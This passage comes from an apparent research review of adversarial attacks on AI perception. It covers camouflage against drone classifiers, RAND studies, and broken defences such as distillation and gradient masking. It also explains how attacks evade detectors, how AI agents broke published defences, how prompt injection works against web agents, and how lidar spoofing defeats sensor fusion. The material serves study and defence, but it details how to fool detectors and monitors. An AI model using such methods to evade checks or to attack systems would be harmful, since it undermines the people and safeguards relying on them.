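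The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* had earlier called the tactic's effectiveness unknown, and a Ukrainian raid in June 2025 did not settle the question. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and hit more than 40 aircraft. Forecast International's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Bomber Fleet in Elaborate Drone Plot* (2025) notes that footage showed tyres on the wings of some of the aircraft. This does not show that tyres fail to deceive AI, because people flew the drones by remote control, watching live video, and a person can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it. AI probably helped with the aiming, though there is no public confirmation that any drone chose its own target. Neither CSIS nor Forecast International compares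 losses among aircraft with and without tyres.

### Stripes on trucks

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian supply trucks painted with bold white patterns began circulating online. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one with zebra-like stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels. Ukraine had been increasing its drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of its drones, the US-made Hornet, reportedly lets an operator select an object, which AI may have flagged, and then completes the attack by itself.

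Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, also expected an unfamiliar pattern to affect a detector's performance. Both predictions follow from how classifiers learn, but neither expert cited a test on a striped truck.

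A detector that flagged anything shaped like a truck would probably detect trucks despite the stripes, but it would also flag civilian trucks, which share the roads where these drones look for military ones. De Cubber similarly noted that nobody would want a model trained on military buses to flag school buses.

The stripes make the trucks far more conspicuous to people. Newdick concludes that they can help only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the vehicle, even through a camera. He supposes the aim is to avoid detection while the drone searches on its own. If the AI never flags a truck, the drone's operator may never look at it. But a drone could learn to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. An infrared camera might hardly register the paint, especially at longer wavelengths. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*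 (2026) adds that much depends on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.

For now, human control of the drones limits what the paint can achieve. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) also describes the drones as still under remote human control, but predicts that AI will take on more of the work and that such camouflage will become common.

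### The race to retrain

Humphreys expected any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", because Ukraine would retrain its classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, Russia would change the paint, and the cycle would start again. RFE/RL suggests that the swirling design may already be a second step in this cycle. The timing only weakly supports this, because Newdick had reported both designs by 1 June, within days of the first pictures. Brave1's spokesman said both sides were continuously adapting but declined to give specifics.

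How long a disguise works depends on how quickly the other side updates its models. Moore complained that some models get an update only about twice a year. If it takes six months to teach a model about tyres, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. The panel's moderator contrasted this with driverless cars, whose makers can count on stop signs staying red. Moore's command was preparing a trial in which five user groups would test image models from five companies without help from the companies' engineers. The hope was that users could label new pictures and retrain a model themselves.

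Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues are more optimistic about the repair in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US military by the research organisation RAND. They estimate that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks, and distributing it as a software update would take hours. They give no fixed figure for how long it would take to notice the attack, because that depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people make spot checks.

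Their study also tested retraining. They trained a detector to find military vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which a moving radar builds up from many echoes. They then digitally added a simulated metal reflector, one foot wide, to the centre of each vehicle, where it showed up as a bright spot. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%, then returned to 56% after retraining on images with reflectors. The defender in this test knew exactly what the disguise looked like and had plenty of examples. A drone unit facing a new paint scheme would first have to collect examples, and its own detector may be missing the vehicles it needs to collect them from.

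### A guess and a calculation

Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone computed the stripes from a model. Whoever painted them may have assumed that Ukraine's classifiers had not been trained on trucks painted that way. An attacker who computes a pattern from the gradients of the target model, or of a substitute, can measure its effect on that model before painting anything. If the defender retrains the classifier, the painter has to guess at another unfamiliar design, while the attacker using gradients can run the search again with access to the new model or a good substitute.

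Guesswork may still have some effect, as the random blocks of colour did in Yeghiazaryan's simulations. An army with a captured drone could also show it trucks in several paint schemes and keep the scheme in which the drone recognised them least often, without calculating a gradient. The photographs cannot show whether Russia did this.

### The case for doubt

The title of a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and others, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, sums up one sceptical view. According to Zhang and colleagues, Gilmer and others had concluded in 2018 that many of the field's threat models were unrealistic or contrived. The RAND study tests this doubt in a military scenario, in which one side uses cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable vehicle that the enemy is trying to hide. The study assumes that the enemy cannot alter the digital files, because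 anyone who had broken into the network could do more damage in other ways than by changing pixels.

The first experiment does little to support the sceptics. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple network that classified 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method while varying what the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
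| The finished network, with all its weights | 8% |
| Its architecture and training data | 10% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping everything secret raised accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy rose by just two more points. They caution that CIFAR-10 is very uniform, which may have made the attacker's substitute model unusually close to the target. As a precaution against theft, they also tried training several models on separate parts of the data and keeping the spares in reserve. With three models, each was only 10% to 12% accurate under the same attack, compared with 18% for the single model, because each had learned from less data.

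The doubts come from a desert test in which researchers fixed printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors, and in digital tests the patches had cut detection to almost nothing. On the real Jeep, the patches could confuse a detector at about 100 feet, so that it reported two objects instead of one. Much above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft operate, which rules it out for anything that moves.

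They add that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would fail in one frame out of a hundred. At 30 frames per second, the detector would find the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. Like Wang's formula for road signs, this calculation assumes that errors are independent. But consecutive frames look nearly the same, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer. The study also gives no miss rates for the printed patches, and two of the three detectors were not meant for desert scenes.

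The height limit may also matter less in Ukraine than in the RAND scenario. An attack drone gets much closer to its target than a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet does, and a broad stripe along the whole side of a truck should be visible from farther away than a finely detailed patch.

A test with sound recordings supports the claim that attackers have easier methods available. Zhang and colleagues attacked a system that had to identify the speaker in clips from 100 Mandarin speakers. They compared an audio version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with three crude changes to the clips that require no knowledge of the system.

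| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by 10%, which a listener would not notice, did significant damage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the calculated attack, which was designed to make software transcribe the wrong words, not to disguise the speaker. It did this every time in digital tests, for example by making software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". But it failed when the team played the audio into a microphone and sent it by radio. The calculated attack was much harder to detect in a statistical analysis of the clips than the crude changes were, which would have been an advantage if it had worked over the radio.

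The same reasoning applies to radar. An enemy able to transmit false echoes can hide an object from both people and software, so it has little reason to design a signal that fools only the software. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They left decoys for future work, although decoys are a standard method in the war in Ukraine. The War Zone reports that both sides use them, Ukraine more than Russia. Decoys fit the sceptics' view of how real attackers work, but the study's reassuring conclusion does not cover them.

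### Reasons to expect more

In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, two other RAND researchers, Waltzman and Szayna (2019), had argued for taking the threat more seriously. They expect machine learning systems to become more attractive targets as armies rely on them more. An attacker can deceive one without breaking into it, by giving it something misleading to observe. The researchers' example is a tank brigade whose vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, so its crews shoot at their own side. They adapted it from a real battle in which tank crews made the same mistake without such a system.

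The tools are easy to obtain. Academics publish most new attacks openly, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and public software libraries contain many of the standard ones. The RAND team replicated many published attacks but not all, and suspected that authors had picked their best examples. The team's survey of audio attacks found newer methods that work over the air without knowledge of the model, at least in quiet laboratories, and the team thought these might be close to militarily useful.

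Military researchers are interested too. *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, by Chen of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, simulates an air attack on an airfield in a commercial wargame. Without deception, the attackers found the airfield in a second and destroyed it in six minutes with no losses. When it carried adversarial patterns, they took 358 seconds to find it, lost four aircraft and gave up. But Chen set the chance of recognition to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 instead of measuring how any pattern affects a detector. The simulation shows how much could depend on recognition under that assumption, but it doesn't test whether a pattern could lower recognition that much.

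Concern has also spread from the battlefield to arms control, where analysts increasingly want AI to search satellite images. Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026) addresses threats to this kind of analysis. Her earlier conference abstract, *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), lists four: poisoned training data, inputs that evade the model, attempts to infer what data it holds, and attempts to copy it. Her proposed defence combines technical measures, such as quality control of data and models, with better-informed analysts and plans for when the system fails. The research on attacks that the 2026 article cites is mostly laboratory work, including Papernot's substitute attack and the backdoor by Dräger and colleagues. This research justifies precaution, but it does not show that any state has fooled a satellite analyst's software.

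A computed pattern is more plausible on a suspected nuclear site than on a truck. The site stays in one place, its owner can paint a whole roof, and satellites pass over on predictable orbits. The RAND study's objection about size is weakest here, because the study accepts that very large patches might suit stationary, valuable targets. The pattern might be obvious to anyone who looked at the image, but automated search is meant to cover more ground than people can examine.

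### The missing measurements

A detector that misses a target raises no alarm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the defender at a disadvantage, because attacks that hide objects are meant to go unnoticed. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried such attacks, but it also isn't evidence that anyone has succeeded.

Footage from the war can't show how often painted stripes protect trucks from drones, because it mostly records the failures. A video of a drone hitting a striped truck shows that the paint failed once, but there is no video of a truck that a drone never noticed.

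A useful test would compare painted and unpainted trucks of the same type, filmed by the same camera from the same distances in similar light, and count how often a known version of the detector missed each. It would also need to count false alarms on civilian vehicles, because a detector can lower its miss rate by flagging almost everything. The software's misses would have to be counted separately from the operator's, and the count repeated after the detector was retrained. Controlled tests such as Di's with the wrapped Peugeot have done part of this comparison on public detectors. Ukraine could run the test itself by painting a few captured trucks, but it would have good reason to keep the results secret.

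## Can the classifier itself be hardened?

An army that retrains its classifier after each new paint scheme can respond only to disguises it has already seen. A hardened classifier would resist a family of alterations before an enemy had tried any of them. Researchers have published hundreds of defences with this aim, but most of those that others later made a serious attempt to break gave little or no protection. The best-known of these failed defences came from Papernot's own group.

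### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a training method that would reduce the gradients attackers use.

Their method adjusts the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the raw class scores z into probabilities:

Fᵢ(x) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

The number T, the temperature, is normally 1. Two classes with raw scores of 5 and 3 then get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. At a temperature of 20 they get 0.52 and 0.48, so a higher temperature makes the network less definite. Defensive distillation trains two networks in turn:

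1. Train a network at a high temperature on the usual labels.
2. Run it on the training images and keep its probabilities as new, "soft" labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

The group ran the saliency-map attack on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, trying to get each image classified as each of the nine other classes. With a training temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The slopes shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. The average slope was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undefended network. *On the Effectiveness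 of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

The argument for the defence had a gap. A higher temperature does make the slopes smaller if the raw scores are fixed, but the finished network runs at a temperature of 1. Papernot and colleagues had only an intuition that the slopes would stay small after the change, and they said it needed more analysis. The slopes did stay tiny, but because the raw scores had grown. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the raw scores by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner added up the sizes of the raw scores for each image and got an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

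If the raw scores of 5 and 3 become 500 and 300, the second class gets a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, at a temperature of 1. That is too small for the software's 32-bit numbers, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. The label changes at the decision boundary, where the two raw scores are equal, and multiplying both by 100 does not change where that is. Distillation had hidden the gradient but had done much less to move the boundary.

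An attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the raw scores by 100 before computing it. Carlini and Wagner (2016) did this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* and made two smaller changes to the saliency-map attack. They reached the target label on 96.4% of digits by altering an average of about 36 pixels. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for the distilled one.

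The three attacks that Carlini and Wagner published the next month never failed. Their L₂ attack needed an average distance of 2.2 against the distilled network on MNIST, compared with 1.76 against an undistilled one, and 0.60 compared with 0.33 on CIFAR-10. When they varied the training temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, the correlation between temperature and this distance was −0.05. Raising the temperature had stopped the older attacks without moving adversarial examples any farther from the original images. Papernot and McDaniel accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade the defence, and proposed a variant.

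### Gradient masking

This kind of failure is called gradient masking. A defence masks the gradient when it hides useful gradients from the attacker but adversarial examples still exist near the original input. Papernot's group introduced the term in its substitute-model paper, which also describes an attack that gets around such defences.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences newly accepted at ICLR, a leading conference, and found that seven relied on masking. The table shows the forms the masking took and how an attacker can respond.

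| What hides the gradient | The attacker's response |
|---|---|
| A step with no usable slope, such as rounding the pixel values | Run the real step, but compute the slope from a smooth approximation of it |
| Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long chain of computation in which slopes vanish or explode | Search over a different variable, chosen so that the chain drops out |

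An attacker needs only an approximate gradient to defeat a defence that rounds pixel values. If the defence rounds 0.537 to 0.5, a tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the rounded picture looks much like the original, so the attacker can feed the rounded picture to the network, compute the gradient there, and apply it to the original as if no rounding had taken place. Each step is slightly wrong, but many steps together still produce an adversarial example.

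With these methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Classifiers using the six were between 0% and 9% accurate under attack, without the adversarial training proposed as an addition to three of the defences. The classifier using the partly broken defence was still 55% accurate, because imperfections in the defence stopped the theoretically best attack from working.

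They also listed signs of masking: a single-step attack does better than one with many steps, an attacker without access to the model does better than one with it, or random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. An attack's success rate should also rise with the size of the perturbation and reach 100% when the size is unlimited, because the attacker can then submit a different picture. If the rate stalls below 100%, the attack is flawed and the measured robustness means little.

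### Training against the attacker

One of the two defences that did not mask gradients was adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small after an attacker has done the worst allowed to each image:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

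The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimisation outside them. In practice, the training software takes a batch of images, alters them by running projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current weights, and updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. It then repeats the process with the next batch and the updated weights. Seven steps of PGD add seven passes through the network to every update, so training takes several times as much computation. Athalye and colleagues could not break this defence. Their attacks left it 47% accurate on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, which was consistent with its inventors' claims.

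A version that needs less computation uses the fast gradient sign method for the inner attack, which adds one extra pass. The danger is that training can lower the loss without making the network harder to fool, by bending the loss surface near each image so that the gradient at the image points in a harmless direction. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) illustrates this with an adversarially trained model that showed masking by the signs above, because perturbations computed on another model did more damage than perturbations computed on the model itself.

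Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Papernot and others proposed in 2017, takes away this shortcut. Some of the adversarial examples in each batch come from other models that were already trained and stay fixed. The network in training cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify them. Athalye and colleagues left the method out of their study because it was proposed only as a defence against black-box attacks. They did test cascade adversarial training, a related method that combines single-step examples with stronger ones made on an earlier model. It kept only 15% accuracy at half the perturbation budget they used on Mądry's defence. Examples made on other models seem to be a poor substitute for a strong attack on the model itself.

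Even trusted methods can mask gradients. Talluri cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, does so under some choices of batch size, learning rate and the weight it gives to robustness. A stronger search may still find a perturbation that PGD missed.

### A guarantee from noise

Certification aims to rule that out with a proof. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and others established in 2019. It takes any classifier, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times over, and returns the label that comes up most often. Suppose the top label has a probability of at least p_A under this noise and no other label exceeds p_B. Then the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an L₂ distance of

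R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values are 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy pictures. When an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies around it moves by the same amount, so the old and new clouds still mostly overlap if r is small compared with σ. Even in the worst case, where all the mislabeled copies lie in the direction of the move, the top label's share falls only to Φ(2.33 − r/σ). That share is 0.91 at a distance of 0.5 and one half at 1.16. The proof does not depend on the type of attack or on what happens inside the network, so masking cannot inflate the result.

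The guarantee lowers clean accuracy, however, because noise of 0.5 is half the range from black to white and the underlying network has to recognise very grainy pictures. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the software estimates it from many noisy copies of each image, which is slow and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

The radius is also small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. A distance of 1.16 spread evenly over them allows each to change by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation that moves every value by four steps, the usual test on ImageNet, has a distance of about 6.1. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly describes typical certified radii as smaller than changes people cannot see.

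A certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same. That doesn't help if the attacker has changed what the picture shows, as Tramèr did with altered digits against a provably robust model. The programs that verify neural networks can also be wrong, and Talluri mentions a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established ones.

### Detecting the altered input

A system that cannot classify an altered image correctly might still detect the alteration and reject the image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven recent papers. It considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained detector.

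Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed against an attacker who didn't know they were there. One used a second network to monitor the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and it caught 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best trained version of this detector caught 81% and raised a false alarm on 28% of ordinary images. Another detector looked for unusual statistical components in images. It worked on MNIST digits because their borders are almost always pure black and the attacks had left faint marks there. It detected nothing on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders.

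An attacker who knows about the detector can treat it as part of the classifier. If Z(x) is the list of raw scores for the ten classes, and D(x) is a detector score that is positive for suspicious images, the attacker adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", with the score

(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ.

Suppose the highest of the ten scores is 8. A detector score of 0.5 gives the new class 12, so it wins, while a score of −0.5 gives it 4, so it loses. The attacker then runs the ordinary attack on the combined model with one of the ten real classes as the target. Any success fools both the classifier and the detector. One detector caught 98% of adversarial digits when the attacker ignored it, but the combined attack fooled it every time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

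Attackers hardly needed to know the exact detector. An attacker who trained a copy on separate data succeeded against a similar defence 98% of the time. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against a fully informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

Deep k-nearest neighbours, a method Papernot and McDaniel introduced in 2018, checks a network's answer against its training data. At each layer, it finds the training images whose internal representations are closest to that of the new image, and checks whether their labels match the answer. For example, suppose the network classifies a sign as a stop sign, and the method finds ten neighbours at each of three layers. If 12 of the 30 neighbours have other labels, the system looks up how often genuine images show at least that much disagreement. If only 2% do, the answer has a credibility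 of 0.02, and the system can decline to give it. A person can also look at the neighbours to help understand the refusal.

One of the ten detectors had already used a similar idea, with discouraging results. It compared a network's last hidden layer for an input with the same layer for training images, and Carlini and Wagner called it, in effect, a nearest-neighbour classifier. It made attacks on digits noticeably harder, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of their own. In 2019 Sitawarin and Wagner devised a gradient-based attack on deep k-nearest neighbours that clearly outperformed earlier attacks on it. Papernot himself expected attackers to adapt to any fixed confidence threshold, and argued only that refusing doubtful inputs makes attacks harder.

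### Why the tests misled people

All these defences had passed tests when their inventors published them. The tests mostly used attacks designed for undefended networks and included no adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. When an attack fails, the result looks the same whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak, and a researcher who hopes the defence works has little reason to find out which.

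Adapting an attack to a detector is not enough to test it either, because the attack may be poorly designed, which can make the detector look robust. One of the ten detectors switched off parts of the network at random and flagged images whose label kept changing. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the eleventh-class method, it still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the failure to a badly scaled loss function, wrote a different one, and defeated the detector.

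Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does. *Laundering AI Authority* reports that a later study found adaptive attacks broke all thirteen defences it examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020, when the problem was already well known. A newer approach uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classification. According to Talluri, its apparent robustness collapsed when researchers computed the gradients correctly and drew enough random samples.

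Systems that read and act on web pages are going through the same cycle. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study in which attacks bypassed twelve text-based defences against malicious prompts, and another in which they bypassed all eight tested. Its own attacker puts visible instructions on a page and has up to ten rounds to refine them using the defended system's responses. The attacker starts afresh for each defence, because an attack tuned to one may be a poor test of another.

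### Letting AI agents do the breaking

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason so few defences get a proper test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work. Each agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to produce images that defeat it. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences, plus 24 that two researchers had rewritten in clean, simple code for a course.

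An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the published defences. The best agent on the published defences broke 21%. A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, while an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course versions. Those models are well behind the ones available in late 2026, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now.

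The gap between the two sets suggests that untidy research code was a bigger obstacle for the agents than the defences themselves. Such code also makes defences hard for outsiders to check. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitably varied defences with public code, but most still did not run after a few hours of work, and they ended up with defences from 46 papers. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defence did not help them much, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out an attack rather than thinking of one.

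If software agents could attack classifiers automatically and at low cost, a buyer could use them to test a hardened classifier before relying on it. An enemy who had captured the classifier could use the same agents to look for ways to deceive it.

### The price of robustness

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. The hardened models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model in each of four categories, next to the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model.

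| Images and perturbation budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L₂ distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Much of this is progress. Mądry's hardened network was less than 50% accurate on CIFAR-10 at the same attack budget, and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues described adversarial training as difficult at the scale of ImageNet. But the attacker can still turn a correct answer into a wrong one on about 18% of CIFAR-10 pictures. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best model gets more than half of the attacked pictures wrong.

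In every category, the robust models' clean accuracy is 4 to 21 points below that of the best ordinary models. These gaps overstate the loss from hardening a little, because the ordinary models often have more powerful designs. Where Bunzel could find the clean accuracy of the same design without hardening, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.0 in the L₂ category, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

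Whether hardening is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur, the same probability that appears in the no free lunch theorem. If an ordinary classifier gets every attacked picture wrong and all errors are equally serious, the hardened model makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of pictures are attacked on CIFAR-10, or about 16% on ImageNet. A driverless car will hardly ever meet that many altered signs, though an error on a sign chosen by an attacker could do far more harm than an ordinary one. A sensor used to detect vehicles that an enemy is trying to hide might well face a higher rate of attack.

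The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues still presented classifiers of this kind as the state of the art for ImageNet. On a sample of 1,000 pictures, the best of their four classified 79.7% correctly when the images were unaltered and 62.3% under AutoAttack. They used the leaderboard from February 2025, so better models may exist.

### Outside the budget

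A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by about 3% of its range. A white sticker on a black surface changes the values there by the whole range, 32 times the budget. So these scores don't measure resistance to the stickers on Eykholt's stop sign, the umbrella that drew in a drone or the word "iPod" on an apple.

A defender can train against stickers or rotations too, but has to specify the set of changes in advance, and robustness to one set carries over poorly to others. Talluri cites a test by Dai and others of 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing.

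An enemy on a battlefield has that choice and can also use sensor spoofing or decoys, which hardening the classifier does nothing to stop.

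## Does checking one sensor against another protect the system?

A sticker that fools a camera barely changes a lidar scan, and false laser points may not appear in the camera image. A system with both sensors can therefore compare them and may catch deceptions that a hardened classifier would miss. Sensor fusion combines data or conclusions from several sensors into one estimate. Engineers also use it to improve accuracy, because sensors have different strengths. A camera records colour and lettering but does not measure distance directly, a lidar measures distance but not colour, and a radar measures speed and works in fog.

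### Combining data or combining conclusions

Early fusion combines the data before the system has recognised anything. For example, software can use the known positions of the two sensors to project each lidar point onto the camera image, then pass the result to a single network. In late fusion, separate software for each sensor reaches its own conclusion before the system combines them. If the lidar software and the camera software each draw a box around a car, and the boxes overlap enough, the system treats the two as one car. Many recent designs fall in between and merge features that separate networks have computed.

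According to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware.AI use fixed rules to combine conclusions from different sensors. Engineers can debug such rules more easily than a neural network and can add their own safety rules.

The rule for combining sensor detections affects which deceptions are easy. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of obstacles, independently. A system that reports an obstacle when either sensor detects one misses only 1%, but an attacker can create a false obstacle by fooling just one sensor. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false obstacles harder to create, but the system then misses 19% of real ones, and an attacker can hide an object by fooling just one sensor.

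### What redundancy can guarantee

With a third sensor, the system can take a vote. If each sensor errs independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8% of the time. But an adversary who controls two of the sensors decides every vote. Even one corrupted sensor does a lot of harm. If it always gives the wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever either of the other two errs, which is 19% of the time. A single uncorrupted sensor would do better.

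A majority vote among 2f + 1 sensors tolerates f corrupted ones, because the other f + 1 outvote them. For numerical measurements, taking the median gives the same protection. If three sensors measure the distance to a car as 50, 51 and 5 metres, and the 5 is false, the median is still 50. The guarantee assumes that all the uncorrupted sensors measure the same thing correctly, that the attacker cannot corrupt more than f sensors, and that nobody tampers with the step that combines the readings.

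Secure state estimation extends this result to moving systems whose sensors measure different things. In the simplest version, the state x, such as a car's position and speed, changes according to a known rule, and each sensor i reports some part of it:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ, yᵢ,ₜ = Cᵢxₜ + eᵢ,ₜ.

The last term, e, is whatever the attacker adds, and is zero for an uncorrupted sensor. If the attacker can corrupt any f sensors, the system is guaranteed to recover the state only if the readings would still determine it after the loss of any 2f sensors. Suppose two different states would fit the readings that remain after losing some set of 2f sensors. The attacker can make half of that set report the false state while the other half reports the true one. The system can't distinguish this from the case where the false state is the real one and the attacker has corrupted the other half, because the readings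 are exactly the same.

Having more sensors therefore does not always protect a system. A car with one satellite receiver and three speedometers has four sensors, but the speedometers cannot reveal an attack that shifts the reported position by a constant 20 metres. A second receiver would reveal the conflict but not which receiver was wrong. A third would let the car identify the false one. These results are exact only when the rule of motion is known and there is no noise.

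A camera, a lidar and a radar are different kinds of sensor, so the case for a vote among them is weaker than the bound implies. The bound also does not account for how hard it is to corrupt one more sensor. If a single object or trick can mislead all three, having three gives little protection.

### False points behind a real car

Fusing camera and lidar data usually stops crude spoofing. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues added false points to recorded lidar scans without regard to the camera images. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three fusion algorithms. A fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

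They then devised the frustum attack, which defeats fusion without interfering with the camera. A single camera shows a car's direction but cannot measure its distance. The image is consistent with a car anywhere in the frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that extends from the lens through the car and beyond. False lidar points placed in this region therefore appear to match the camera image. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is but nothing about the software. In one example, 20 false points placed 7 metres behind a car made a fusion algorithm report the car there, even though the lidar had 238 genuine points on the real car.

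Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven algorithms, four of which used fusion. They varied the number of false points from 2 to 200 and the points' distance from the real car. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination produced a false object. At 35 metres, some combination hid about half of the real cars from every algorithm except EPNet. A car counted as vulnerable if any combination worked, so an attacker with only one try would succeed less often.

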